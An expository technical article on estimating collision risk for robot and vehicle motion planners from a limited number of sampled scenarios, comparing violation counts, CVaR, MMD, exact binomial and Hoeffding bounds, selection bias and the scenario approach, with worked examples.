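# Estimating Collision Risk from a Limited Number of Sampled Scenarios: Violation Counts, Conditional Value at Risk and Kernel Distances

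## Where the error in a sampled risk constraint comes from

A motion planner is the software in a self-driving car or mobile robot that chooses how the vehicle will move over the next few seconds. The future movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians are uncertain, and sometimes so is the grip of the vehicle's own tyres. Engineers therefore usually limit the probability of a collision, to 5% or 1% for example, rather than require a plan to be safe in every conceivable future. The planner then searches for the quickest or smoothest plan within that limit. In most realistic settings the probability can't be calculated exactly, so the planner estimates it from a limited number of simulated futures, and the estimate can be wrong.

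### Why planners sample

A formula for the collision probability exists in a few simple cases. For example, if an obstacle's position follows a normal distribution and the vehicle obeys linear equations, the chance of crossing a straight boundary comes from a standard table. However, Sharma and Singh (2024) point out in *MMD-OPT* that current traffic predictors are deep generative models, neural networks that produce possible trajectories, and that the distribution of those trajectories can have any shape. It may have several peaks, because a neighbouring car tends either to keep its lane or to change it. Often the planner has only trajectories drawn from the predictor.

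The vehicle's own motion raises the same difficulty. *Trajectory Optimization Under Stochastic Dynamics Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Sharma and Singh, 2025) treats slippage as a random error in acceleration and steering, which may grow with the size of the command, as on an icy road. Nonlinear equations of motion turn these errors into positions whose distribution usually has no known formula. A planner can linearise the equations and assume normal noise, but its risk estimate may then be poor. It can avoid these simplifications by simulation, repeatedly drawing a random error and running the equations forward.

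Each repetition takes computing time, because the planner has to check every candidate plan against every simulated future and replan several times a second. In *CC-VPSTO*, for example, Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated robot 100 futures to plan with and assumed four new plans a second. Sampling error matters in practice because planners are limited to sample sizes like this.

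### Plan, scenario and collision probability

A *plan* is the trajectory or sequence of control commands being checked for safety. A *scenario* is one sampled possible future. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023) define it in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* as a trajectory for each obstacle over the whole planning period. N is the number of scenarios.

For each plan and scenario the planner computes a *constraint value*, a number that is positive when the plan collides in that scenario. The *residual* is the same number with negative values replaced by zero. It is zero exactly when there is no collision, and otherwise it records how deep the collision is. The *collision probability* p is the true probability that the plan collides at any time over its whole duration. A *chance constraint* is the requirement that p be at most a tolerated level α:

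P(constraint value > 0) ≤ α.

A car passes an obstacle at a gap of x metres. The obstacle may move towards the car or away from it, and its encroachment on the gap is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 m. The plan is the choice of x, a scenario is one sampled encroachment, and the constraint value is the encroachment minus x. A gap of 0.82 m is 1.64 standard deviations, which gives a collision probability of 5%. A gap of 0.5 m gives 16%, and a gap of 1 m gives 2.3%. Because a formula gives the exact collision probability here, we can check any sampled estimate against it.

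### One constraint for the whole trajectory

A real plan runs through many short time steps. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) warn in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* that limiting the collision probability at each step separately does not bound the risk over the whole trajectory. Suppose the car needs 20 time steps to pass the obstacle and has a 5% chance of contact at each, which satisfies a 5% limit per step. If the obstacle shifts once and stays there, the same 5% of scenarios collide at every step, and the risk of the whole manoeuvre is 5%. If collisions at different steps are independent, the risk is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If no scenario collides at more than one step, it is 100%.

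To estimate the collision probability of a whole path, some planners add up the per-step probabilities, which always gives an upper bound, and others multiply the per-step chances of staying safe, as if the steps were independent. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, tested both methods on a simulated robot moving in the plane. On paths whose true collision probability was about 1%, addition gave 23% and multiplication 20%. Finer time steps increase the error, because neighbouring steps are then nearly copies of each other. As the number of steps rises, the sum goes to infinity and the product formula to 100%, whatever the true risk. Coarse steps can miss a collision that happens between two of them.

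Overstating the risk errs towards caution, and Janson and colleagues grant that the crude figures may still rank plans correctly. But it can force the planner to take a detour or leave it with no acceptable plan. In the running example, a planner that overstated the risk twentyfold would accept only gaps with a true risk of 0.25% or less, so it would need 1.40 m instead of 0.82 m. On a narrow road, it can then be stuck waiting behind the obstacle.

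To avoid counting a scenario more than once, the planner takes the largest violation at any time step and against any obstacle as that scenario's constraint value. A scenario that collides at three successive steps then counts once. For example, *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on trajectory prediction, describes a planner that draws 500 complete trajectories and brakes if the share that enter the collision radius at one or more steps is too high.

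### Three figures from one list

Given a plan and N scenarios, the planner computes N residuals, most of them zero. In *MMD-OPT*, Sharma and Singh compare three risk measures computed from such a list. The *violation fraction* is the share of residuals above zero. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the largest α share of the residuals. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a distance between the list and a list of zeros, calculated with a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two numbers are.

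Suppose 40 scenarios at a gap of 0.82 m contain two collisions, one 0.10 m deep and one 0.30 m deep. The violation fraction is 5%, and the CVaR for α = 5% is the average of the two depths, 0.20 m. If the second collision were 1.30 m deep, the violation fraction would still be 5%, but the CVaR would rise to 0.70 m. MMD would also rise, by an amount that depends on the kernel. Only the violation fraction is an estimate of p that can be compared directly with α. CVaR and MMD need a further argument to connect them to a probability.

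Lew and colleagues apply CVaR to the constraint values without first setting the negative ones to zero, so scenarios in which the vehicle stays clear can offset shallow collisions. Setting the negative values to zero first can change whether a plan satisfies the constraint.

Papers use *sample average approximation* (SAA) in different ways. In *MMD-OPT* it means the violation fraction, and Brudermüller and colleagues similarly use it for approximating a collision probability by the share of colliding samples. Lew and colleagues use it for the general technique of replacing an expectation in an optimisation problem with an average over samples, and they apply it to CVaR. Comparing "SAA" with "CVaR" therefore means comparing two quantities in *MMD-OPT*, but would make no sense in Lew and colleagues' terms. The broader meaning is better, with "violation fraction" reserved for the share of scenarios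 that collide.

### Sampling error, selection bias and model error

*Sampling error* arises even when the plan is fixed in advance and the scenario generator is perfect. With the gap at 0.82 m, a set of 100 scenarios contains five collisions on average, but one set may contain two and another nine. The standard deviation of the violation fraction is 2.2 percentage points, nearly half of the 5% collision probability it estimates. With 10,000 scenarios it is 0.22 points. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of scenarios, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

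*Selection bias* makes the sampled risk too low on average. It arises when the planner uses the same scenarios to choose the plan and to judge it. If a car may pass as closely as it can while no more than 5 of its 100 scenarios collide, it will narrow the gap until it reaches the sixth-largest sampled encroachment. The violation fraction is then 5%, but the true collision probability averages 5.9% over repeated draws, because the planner has fitted the gap to these particular scenarios. Brudermüller and colleagues explain that the scenarios are independent of each other but the chosen plan depends on all of them, which breaks the independence assumption behind the usual statistics for counting. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) reports the same effect outside robotics. Solutions optimised on samples often violate the true constraint in a knapsack problem, where the task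 is to pack the most valuable load under a limit that may be exceeded only with small probability.

More scenarios reduce this bias too. In the gap example, the average true risk falls to 5.1% with 1,000 scenarios. For CVaR constraints, Lew and colleagues proved that enough scenarios can make the violation left after optimisation arbitrarily small, provided that the dynamics and constraints are sufficiently smooth. Their bound applies to the plan the optimiser returns, so it includes the effect of selection. The bias shrinks more slowly when the planner can reach more plans, because a wider search has more chances to find one that meets the constraint only on the sampled scenarios.

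*Model error* is the difference between the scenario generator and the world. De Groot and colleagues note that when a prediction model supplies the distribution, their guarantee applies only to the model's estimate of it. Suppose the true standard deviation of the encroachment is 0.6 m but the generator uses 0.5 m. At a gap of 0.82 m, the real risk is 8.6%, but the violation fraction converges to 5% as N grows.

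A generator can also leave out a whole manoeuvre. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes a scene in which the predictor Trajectron++ did not predict that a nearby car might turn right, and the planner that relied on it missed the risk of collision. Drawing more samples hardly helps when the predictor gives the turn almost no probability. Such omissions may also occur when the surroundings change and the trajectories met on the road come from a different distribution than the training data, which *When Environments Shift* (2026) calls distribution shift.

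*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) shows how large the error can become. In its experiment, a simulated robot drove along a corridor among pedestrians, using a pedestrian predictor that was deliberately made overconfident. In the densest crowd, the planner's predicted collision risk for the next time step averaged below 0.1%, but the robot was within collision distance of a person in about 5% of the time steps. The planner used 20,000 sample points per time step, so a shortage of samples can hardly explain a gap of fifty times or more.

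Widening the assumed uncertainty does not reliably help. When Serfling and colleagues inflated the uncertainty of both the pedestrians' paths and the robot's own position, the robot completed 67% of its runs in that crowd, compared with 95% when they inflated only the pedestrians'. The probability had spread over such a large area that the estimated risk at any one place fell, and the robot sped up. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planning succeeded more often with predictors whose stated confidence matched the frequency of actual outcomes, and that a smaller average prediction error did not by itself produce better plans.

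Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, measured the combined effect of all three errors. In 300 recorded driving sessions, they compared the safety margin forecast for the selected plan with the margin that followed. For the forecast to hold in 90% of sessions, they had to subtract 1.43 m from it when it was based on a single predicted future, but only 0.03 m when it was based on an average over the worst sampled futures. The second correction is small because an average over the worst futures is already pessimistic, and in these data that pessimism roughly cancelled the errors. It therefore does not show that the predictor was accurate to 3 cm.

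### "Below 5%" and "95% confident"

"The collision risk of this plan is below 5%" means that fewer than 5 in 100 possible futures end in a collision, which is either true or false for a given plan. "We are 95% confident that the risk is below 5%" also describes the procedure that produced the claim. If we drew the N scenarios afresh many times and applied the same procedure each time, at most 5% of the draws would lead to a false claim. This share is the *failure probability* δ, and the confidence is 1 − δ. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), which concerns the scheduling of power stations, describes δ as the risk of having drawn a "bad" set of scenarios.

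A gap of 0.75 m has a true collision probability of 6.7%, which violates a 5% limit. But about a third of all possible sets of 100 scenarios contain five or fewer collisions at that gap. A planner that accepts any plan with at most five collisions would therefore accept this one about a third of the time, and it could not detect the mistake from the violation fraction, which would be within the limit. Lowering the permitted count can make such mistakes as rare as δ requires.

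The levels α and δ need not be equal. An engineer may tolerate a 5% collision risk and still want 99.9% confidence that the plan stays within that limit. When both levels are 5%, the overall collision probability is at most 9.75%, because up to 5% of draws may yield a plan with no guarantee and the remaining plans may each carry a 5% risk. This bound is a worst case, since an unlucky draw usually yields a plan only slightly over the limit. Frequent replanning creates more chances for error. At four plans a second, δ = 5% allows an average of up to twelve plans a minute that exceed the risk limit.

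Neither percentage accounts for model error, because δ covers only the chance of unlucky draws from the generator. If the generator assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 m, enough scenarios can give 99.9% confidence that a gap of 0.83 m keeps the risk below 5%. But if the true standard deviation is 0.6 m, the risk at that gap is 8.3%.

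## Counting collisions for a fixed plan

Suppose an engineer settles on a gap of 0.82 m first and draws the scenarios afterwards. Every scenario then has the same probability p of a collision, independently of the others, and the number of collisions K behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. It follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios out of N. Only N and p enter the formula. The robot may have two joints or twenty and the obstacle may move in any way at all, because each scenario contributes only a yes or a no. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, rely on this to give guarantees for arbitrarily complex robots. Their scenarios may come from a physics simulator, a learned predictor or repeated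 runs of a physical machine.

### The relative error of a count

The violation fraction K/N has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N), as Hsu (2023) derives in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − p)/(pN)).

With 100 scenarios, the relative standard error of the estimated collision probability is 44% if the true probability is 5%, and 99% if it is 1%. A plan with a 1% risk has one collision per 100 scenarios on average. But 37% of sets of 100 contain no collision, and 26% contain two or more, which makes the plan look at least twice as dangerous as it is.

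The absolute error is smaller for the safer plan, 1.0 percentage points against 2.2. But it shrinks more slowly than p, so the relative error is larger when collisions are rarer. For a relative error of 10%, the planner needs 1,900 scenarios if p is 5%, 9,900 if p is 1% and 99,900 if p is 0.1%. Brudermüller and colleagues mention importance sampling as one remedy. It draws dangerous scenarios more often and corrects for this by weighting.

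### Two upper bounds on the collision probability

A safety requirement usually calls for an upper limit on p that holds with confidence 1 − δ, rather than an accurate value of p. There are two standard ways to get this limit from a collision count.

The simpler one uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for sums of independent variables that each stay within a fixed range. For N zeros and ones, the probability that the violation fraction falls short of p by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, after k observed collisions,

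p ≤ k/N + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

For N = 100 and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.122, a margin of 12.2 percentage points. Even if none of the 100 scenarios collides, the engineer can only conclude that p is at most 12.2%, and therefore cannot use this bound to certify a 5% limit with 100 scenarios.

The exact binomial bound skips the inequality and works with the distribution itself. Write Bin(N, p) for a binomial count with N trials and probability p. After k collisions, the engineer considers every possible value of p and computes how likely k or fewer collisions would have been. This probability falls steadily as p rises. The bound is the largest p for which it is still at least δ:

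upper bound = max{p : P(Bin(N, p) ≤ k) ≥ δ}.

The bound is wrong only if the true p lies above it, which requires an observed count k for which P(Bin(N, p) ≤ k) is below δ at the true p. Counts that low have a combined probability of less than δ, whatever p is. This calculation is often named after Clopper and Pearson, who introduced it in 1934. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends it for judging a classifier on fresh examples, which is the same problem with errors in place of collisions. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, a 2025 paper on predicting which states a system can reach, uses new scenarios and the same formula to bound the chance of leaving the predicted region.

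The two bounds differ widely at N = 100 and 95% confidence:

| Collisions in 100 scenarios | Violation fraction | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 14.2% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 17.2% | 10.2% |

The exact bound is never larger than Hoeffding's, as *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) notes in one of its proofs. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using the exact bound when outcomes are either 0 or 1. Its only drawback is that it takes a few lines of code, whereas Hoeffding's can be computed on a pocket calculator. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for averages of quantities that can take any value in a range, because the binomial distribution doesn't apply to them.

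*What Are the Odds* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compared such intervals for software that verifies systems by simulating them. At a given precision, the exact method needed fewer samples than Hoeffding's even when the observed fraction was one half, the least favourable case for both. A corrected version of Wilson's interval did slightly better near one half, but the exact method gave narrower intervals near 1 and near 0, where collision constraints operate.

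A common shortcut is to treat the violation fraction as normally distributed and add 1.64 estimated standard deviations to get a 95% upper limit. With one collision in 100 scenarios, this gives 2.6%, while the exact limit is 4.7%. With no collisions, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the upper limit is 0%. Langford objects that a perfect score on a finite test can't justify an interval of zero width. The binomial distribution is lopsided when p is small, so the normal curve fits it worst in the range where safety limits lie.

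Vincent and colleagues tested the exact bound on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A run counted as a failure if the robot's torso left its normal height range. They fixed the controller, drew 1,000 fresh batches of 100 runs each and computed the bound for every batch with δ = 20%. The bound fell below the true failure rate in some batches, but in no more than the permitted 20%.

### No collisions at all

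If no scenario collides, the exact bound has a short formula. The probability of zero collisions is (1 − p)^N. Setting it equal to δ and solving for p gives

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

At 95% confidence, the limit is 45% for N = 5, 11% for N = 25 and 3% for N = 100. A planner that checks five predicted paths of a neighbouring car and finds no collisions has therefore ruled out only collision probabilities above 45%. Meggendorfer and colleagues illustrate Hoeffding's inequality with a die that never shows a particular face in five throws. The inequality gives an upper limit of 55% on that face's probability, while the exact formula gives 45% at the same confidence level.

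These figures assume independent scenarios. Langford calls independence the only assumption in this setting that cannot be verified. Suppose a predictor returns 100 trajectories, but only 20 are different and each is repeated five times. If none collides, the correct limit is 14%, the value for N = 20, instead of 3%, the value for N = 100.

Solving for N gives the number of collision-free scenarios needed to certify a limit α:

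N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

Vincent and colleagues derive the same expression for the smallest sample size at which their test can accept a plan. The table compares this size with the one that Hoeffding's bound requires, both for zero observed collisions.

| Risk limit α | Exact bound, 95% confidence | Exact bound, 99.9% confidence | Hoeffding bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 135 | 600 |
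| 1% | 299 | 688 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 1,497,867 |

For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, so N is roughly ln(1/δ)/α, or about 3/α at 95% confidence. Making the risk limit α ten times stricter requires ten times as many scenarios, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires only 2.3 times as many.

With Hoeffding's bound, a limit ten times stricter needs a hundred times as many scenarios. The reason lies in a step that connects the two bounds. Langford starts from the Chernoff bound, which for a violation fraction q = k/N below p is

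P(Bin(N, p) ≤ k) ≤ exp(−N · KL(q, p)), with KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

KL, the relative entropy, measures how unlikely a coin that lands heads with probability p is to produce a fraction q of heads. For q = 0 it equals −ln(1 − p), and the bound becomes (1 − p)^N, the exact probability of no collisions in N scenarios. Replacing KL with the smaller and simpler expression 2(p − q)² gives Hoeffding's formula. For q = 0 and p = 1%, this replaces 0.01005 with 0.0002. Since N multiplies this number in the exponent, Hoeffding's formula requires about 50 times as many scenarios to reach the same δ. At p = 0.1% the factor is about 500.

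The simpler expression, Hoeffding's bound, is accurate when p is near one half, where a yes-or-no outcome has its largest variance, 0.25. At p = 1% the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, but Hoeffding's margin is just as wide. Certifying a 1% limit with it requires shrinking the margin to one percentage point. The margin shrinks like 1/√N, so N must grow like one over the margin squared. The exact bound uses the smaller variance at small p, so N grows only like 1/p. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which tests whether a language model almost never gives a ridiculous answer, met the same difficulty and calls Hoeffding's bound "extremely loose" for probabilities near 0 or 1. The Chernoff version of its test needed fewer than 10,000 samples.

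### How many collisions to allow

Most planners accept a plan if at most a set number of scenarios collide, instead of computing a bound. For a 5% limit and 100 scenarios, the obvious choice is to allow five collisions. A plan whose true risk is just above 5% should fail, but it has a 62% chance of five or fewer collisions, so the rule gives only 38% confidence. With 1,000 scenarios and 50 permitted collisions, such a plan passes 54% of the time. As N grows further, this figure approaches 50% because the count becomes almost equally likely to fall above or below its mean. Brudermüller and colleagues accordingly put the rule's confidence at about 50%.

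More scenarios do help in another way, since a plan that passes wrongly is then likely to exceed the limit only slightly. But they can't bring the confidence at the limit itself up to 95%. For that the planner has to allow fewer collisions than αN. Brudermüller and colleagues set the threshold at

k* = the largest k for which P(Bin(N, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ,

and accept a plan only if K ≤ k*. They prove that a plan which violates the chance constraint passes with probability at most δ.

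A plan with collision probability p > α, chosen without reference to the scenarios, passes with probability P(Bin(N, p) ≤ k*). If each scenario is given a random number between 0 and 1 and collides when that number is below p, raising p can only add collisions, so a higher p makes low counts less likely. P(Bin(N, p) ≤ k*) is therefore at most P(Bin(N, α) ≤ k*), which is at most δ by the choice of k*. The argument fails if the planner has adjusted the plan to the same scenarios, since the collision count K is then no longer binomial.

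For N = 100, α = 5% and δ = 5%, a plan with a risk of exactly 5% has no collisions with probability 0.6%, at most one with probability 3.7% and at most two with probability 11.8%. The last probability exceeds δ, so k* = 1, and the planner may accept at most one collision in 100 scenarios rather than five. With 1,000 scenarios, Brudermüller and colleagues obtain a threshold of 38, or 3.8%, which is much nearer to the nominal 5%. With fewer than 59 scenarios, no threshold exists, because even a set with no collisions is too weak as evidence.

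With the corrected threshold and 100 scenarios, the unsafe 0.75 m gap passes 0.8% of the time, about one-fortieth as often as when the planner allows five collisions.

The threshold and the exact bound are two forms of the same test. One collision in 100 gives an exact bound of 4.7%, which is within the limit, and two give 6.2%, which is not. The threshold is more convenient for a planner on a moving vehicle, because an engineer can compute k* once beforehand and the planner only has to count collisions.

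Vincent and colleagues show that the test can also be stated in terms of value at risk (VaR), the level that the constraint value exceeds with probability at most α. For N = 100 and α = 5%, the second-largest of the 100 constraint values is an upper bound on the VaR with 95% confidence. The plan passes if that value is zero or less, which happens exactly when at most one scenario collides. If the plan fails, the value also gives the size of the failure in centimetres.

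The failure probability δ limits how often a bad plan passes, but not the share of bad plans among those that pass. Suppose a planner tests 1,000 candidate plans, each on its own fresh set of 100 scenarios. Ten carry no risk and 990 have a risk just above 5%. All ten safe plans pass, but so do about 37 of the others, so most of the accepted plans exceed the risk limit. A planner that proposes mostly unsafe plans therefore needs a smaller δ.

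At N = 100 the test is also slightly stricter than δ requires, because a count is a whole number. Allowing one collision gives a failure probability of 3.7%, and allowing two gives 11.8%. Meggendorfer and colleagues remark that the name "exact" is therefore a little misleading, because the method guarantees at least the stated confidence and often gives more. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy* (2024), a paper on evaluating robots that learn from demonstrations, removes the slack by adding a random draw to the test. Here the test would accept a plan with two collisions about 16% of the time, which brings the failure probability to exactly 5%. The resulting bound is always tighter than Clopper and Pearson's, noticeably so for small samples. However, two engineers with identical data could then reach opposite verdicts, which would be awkward in a safety case.

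### What the correction costs

A strict threshold also rejects good plans. With 100 scenarios and one permitted collision, a gap of 1 m passes the test only a third of the time, although its true risk of 2.3% is less than half the limit. With 59 scenarios and no permitted collisions, the same gap passes only 26% of the time. Larger samples with more permitted collisions reject fewer good plans at the same δ.

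The number of scenarios needed depends on how far the plan's risk lies below the limit. The 3/α rule applies to plans so safe that collisions hardly ever appear in the sample. For a plan with a 4% risk and a 5% limit, the planner needs about 1,300 scenarios for an even chance of acceptance, because it must detect a difference of one percentage point. Near the limit, N again grows as one over the square of the gap between the risk and the limit, whichever bound is used.

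In the running example, the plan must leave a wider gap because the engineer has only sampled scenarios. If the engineer knew the distribution, a gap of 0.82 m would satisfy the 5% limit. To pass the corrected test nine times out of ten with 100 scenarios, the plan needs a true risk of about 0.5%, which means a gap of 1.28 m. With 1,000 scenarios, a gap of 0.93 m is enough.

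## Choosing the plan on the same scenarios that test it

Planners usually draw one set of scenarios, compare hundreds of candidate plans on it and keep the plan with the lowest objective value among those that pass. This selection biases the chosen plan's test result, so the binomial test alone no longer guarantees its safety.

### How often a dangerous plan looks perfect

If an engineer tests a single plan with a true collision probability of 10% on 20 scenarios, the chance of seeing no collisions is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose the engineer has 100 candidate plans, all with a 10% risk, whose collisions are independent of one another. On average 12 of them pass all 20 scenarios, and the chance that none does is about two in a million. A planner that searches these candidates for a collision-free plan will almost always find one and report a risk of zero, although the plan's true risk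 is 10%.

In practice, candidate plans are rarely independent. Two plans that differ by 2 cm collide in almost the same scenarios, so trying the second adds little to the chance of choosing a plan that looks safe only by luck.

### Why a single adjustable gap is harmless

In the running example the planner can adjust only the gap. Suppose it chooses the smallest gap that passes the test on 100 sampled scenarios. The true risk then exceeds 5% in 62% of draws if the test permits five collisions, and in 3.7% if it permits only one. A plan fixed in advance with a true risk of exactly 5% would pass the two tests with these same probabilities, so the guarantee of the corrected threshold still holds exactly.

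It holds because any scenario that hits a car at 0.82 m also hits a car at every smaller gap. The planner can therefore end up below 0.82 m only if no more than the permitted number of sampled encroachments exceed 0.82 m. That count is binomial because the 0.82 m gap was not chosen using the sampled scenarios.

The argument no longer holds when unsafe plans can fail in different scenarios. If the car chooses among several routes, each with its own obstacle moving independently, and takes the route with the smallest permitted gap, the chosen gap is unsafe whenever any route permits an unsafe gap. With one permitted collision in 100 scenarios, the failure probability is 3.7% for one route, 7.3% for two, 31% for ten and 53% for twenty. The threshold and scenarios are the same in each case.

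### Bounds that hold for every candidate at once

One remedy is to demand a guarantee that covers all candidates together. If an engineer lists M plans before drawing the scenarios, the probability that at least one unsafe plan passes is at most M times the probability for a single plan. Testing each plan at δ/M instead of δ therefore restores the confidence, whichever plan the planner picks. With no permitted collisions, the number of scenarios becomes

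N ≥ ln(δ/M) / ln(1 − α).

For a 5% risk limit and 95% confidence, 59 scenarios suffice for one plan, 149 for a list of 100 plans and 328 for a list of a million. Ten times as many candidates require only about 45 more scenarios, because each additional scenario cuts an unsafe plan's chance of passing by at least 5%. These numbers hold however similar or different the candidates are.

However, the list must be fixed before the scenarios are drawn. An optimiser that proposes new candidates after seeing how earlier ones fared might have proposed different ones if the scenarios had been different, so M must count every plan it could have proposed. Suppose a path in the plane is defined by two via-points, which it must pass through, and each of their four coordinates lies on a grid of 100 positions. M is then 100 million, which requires 418 collision-free scenarios.

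For plans that vary continuously, the list is infinite and something else has to take the place of ln M. *Rademacher complexity*, written R, is one such measure. Give every scenario a random sign, plus or minus one, and for each plan add up the signs of the scenarios in which it collides and divide by N. R is the largest such value over all plans, averaged over the signs and over the draw of scenarios. It is zero if there is only one plan, and one half if some plan can match any pattern of signs. Brudermüller and colleagues use it in a bound that holds for all plans simultaneously with confidence 1 − δ:

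p ≤ K/N + 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

The last term is Hoeffding's margin for a single plan, and 2R is the price of free choice. For a disc-shaped robot avoiding m disc-shaped obstacles in the plane at H time steps, they prove that

R ≤ mH · √(3 ln(eN/3)/(2N)),

where e is Euler's number. Even with one obstacle and one time step, the two margins together come to 64 percentage points for 100 scenarios and 24 points for 1,000. Under a 5% limit, the bound needs about 33,000 scenarios before it accepts even a plan without collisions. With 20 time steps it needs about 16 million.

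Brudermüller and colleagues used this bound as a baseline for their own method. The thresholds they report for it match the formula for a single time step. Their robot's path covers many positions, and a bound that accounted for all of them would be weaker still. Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A scenario approach for non-convex control design*, also note that methods from statistical learning theory apply to non-convex problems but are usually conservative and need many samples. The bound has to hold for every distribution of obstacles and every plan in the family, including the one that looks safest by chance.

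### The scenario approach

A planner doesn't return an arbitrary member of its family of plans. It returns the cheapest plan that passes, and the *scenario approach* uses this fact. The planner draws N scenarios and finds the cheapest plan that collides in none of them. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the usual assumptions. The problem must be convex, which for collisions means that if two plans are safe in a scenario, every plan between them is safe too. There must always be a plan that avoids all the sampled collisions, and the cheapest one must be unique. With d decision variables, the numbers that the planner is free to choose, the failure probability then satisfies

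P(true risk > α) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)^(N − i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability that a plan with a risk of exactly α has at most d − 1 collisions in N scenarios. Choosing d variables therefore reduces confidence as much as permitting d − 1 collisions does for a fixed plan. With 100 scenarios and a 5% limit, the failure probability is at most 0.6% for one variable, 3.7% for two, 44% for five and 97% for ten. At 95% confidence, the planner needs 59 scenarios for one variable, 181 for five and 311 for ten. A plan with a steering and an acceleration command at each of 20 time steps has 40 variables and needs slightly more than 1,000 scenarios.

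The number of variables d matters because a convex problem with d variables has at most d *support scenarios*, those whose removal would change the plan. The gap example has one, the scenario with the largest encroachment. If we draw N + 1 scenarios and set one aside at random, it can collide with the plan computed from the other N only if it is a support scenario of the full set. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios are, so the probability of a collision is at most d/(N + 1). The true risk, averaged over draws of the N scenarios, therefore has the same limit. For five variables and 100 scenarios the limit is 5.0%, but the true risk can still exceed 5% in many individual draws, hence the 44%.

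The same argument explains the average risk of 5.9% when the car is allowed to hit five of its 100 scenarios. The scenario set aside collides only if its encroachment is among the six largest of 101, and 6/101 is 5.9%.

Campi and Garatti (2008) proved in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* that the binomial sum is exact for *fully supported* problems, which always have d support scenarios. Therefore, no tighter bound that depends only on N, d and α can hold for all convex problems. For convex problems that are not fully supported, the sum is only an upper bound. It can be quite conservative when there are few support scenarios compared with the number of variables, according to Berger and Jungers (2025) in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*.

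Requiring a plan to avoid every sampled collision may also force a detour. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* extends the guarantee to a planner that may discard some scenarios before solving the problem. If it discards k scenarios, the sum runs up to k + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(k + d − 1, k) to account for the freedom to choose which ones to drop. With one variable this factor is 1, and the bound reduces to the earlier result for the gap. With two variables and 100 scenarios, discarding one scenario raises the failure bound from 3.7% to 24%.

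### Support scenarios without convexity

Avoiding an obstacle is normally not a convex problem. A car can pass a pedestrian on the left or on the right, but the path halfway between hits the pedestrian. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* points out that the proofs use convexity only to limit the number of support scenarios to d. If an engineer can limit that number in some other way, the guarantee still holds, provided the problem also satisfies the non-degeneracy condition discussed below.

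Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) took a different route and assessed the risk only after finding the solution. Their method looks for a *support subsample*, a subset of the scenarios that would by itself have led to the same plan. If s of the N scenarios form such a subset, then with confidence 1 − δ the true risk is at most

r(s) = 1 − (δ / (N · C(N, s)))^(1/(N − s)), for s < N.

This bound again covers many candidates at once, but the candidates are now groups of scenarios. A plan computed from one fixed group of s scenarios doesn't depend on the other N − s, so if its risk exceeds r, it avoids a collision in all of them with probability at most (1 − r)^(N − s). There are C(N, s) groups of size s, and s ranges from 0 to N − 1. The formula sets r(s) so that these upper limits, summed over all groups, equal δ. It doesn't require convexity, a limit on the number of variables or a particular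 distribution.

The risk limit is high for small samples. With 100 scenarios and 95% confidence, r(1) is 11.6% and r(5) is 24%. The smallest collision-free gap has one support scenario, and the exact limit on its risk is 3.0%, about a quarter of r(1). Larger samples give lower limits. In an example from De Groot and colleagues with 1,000 scenarios and six support scenarios, the risk is at most 5.4%, with a failure probability of one in a million.

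Sharper bounds are available for *non-degenerate* problems, in which the set of scenarios that determines the plan is always unique. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for convex scenario problems, gives an example of a degenerate problem in which one scenario appears twice, so the planner could drop either copy without changing the solution. Garatti and Campi (2023) showed in *Non-convex scenario optimization* that results of this "wait-and-judge" kind, first established for convex problems, also hold for non-convex ones.

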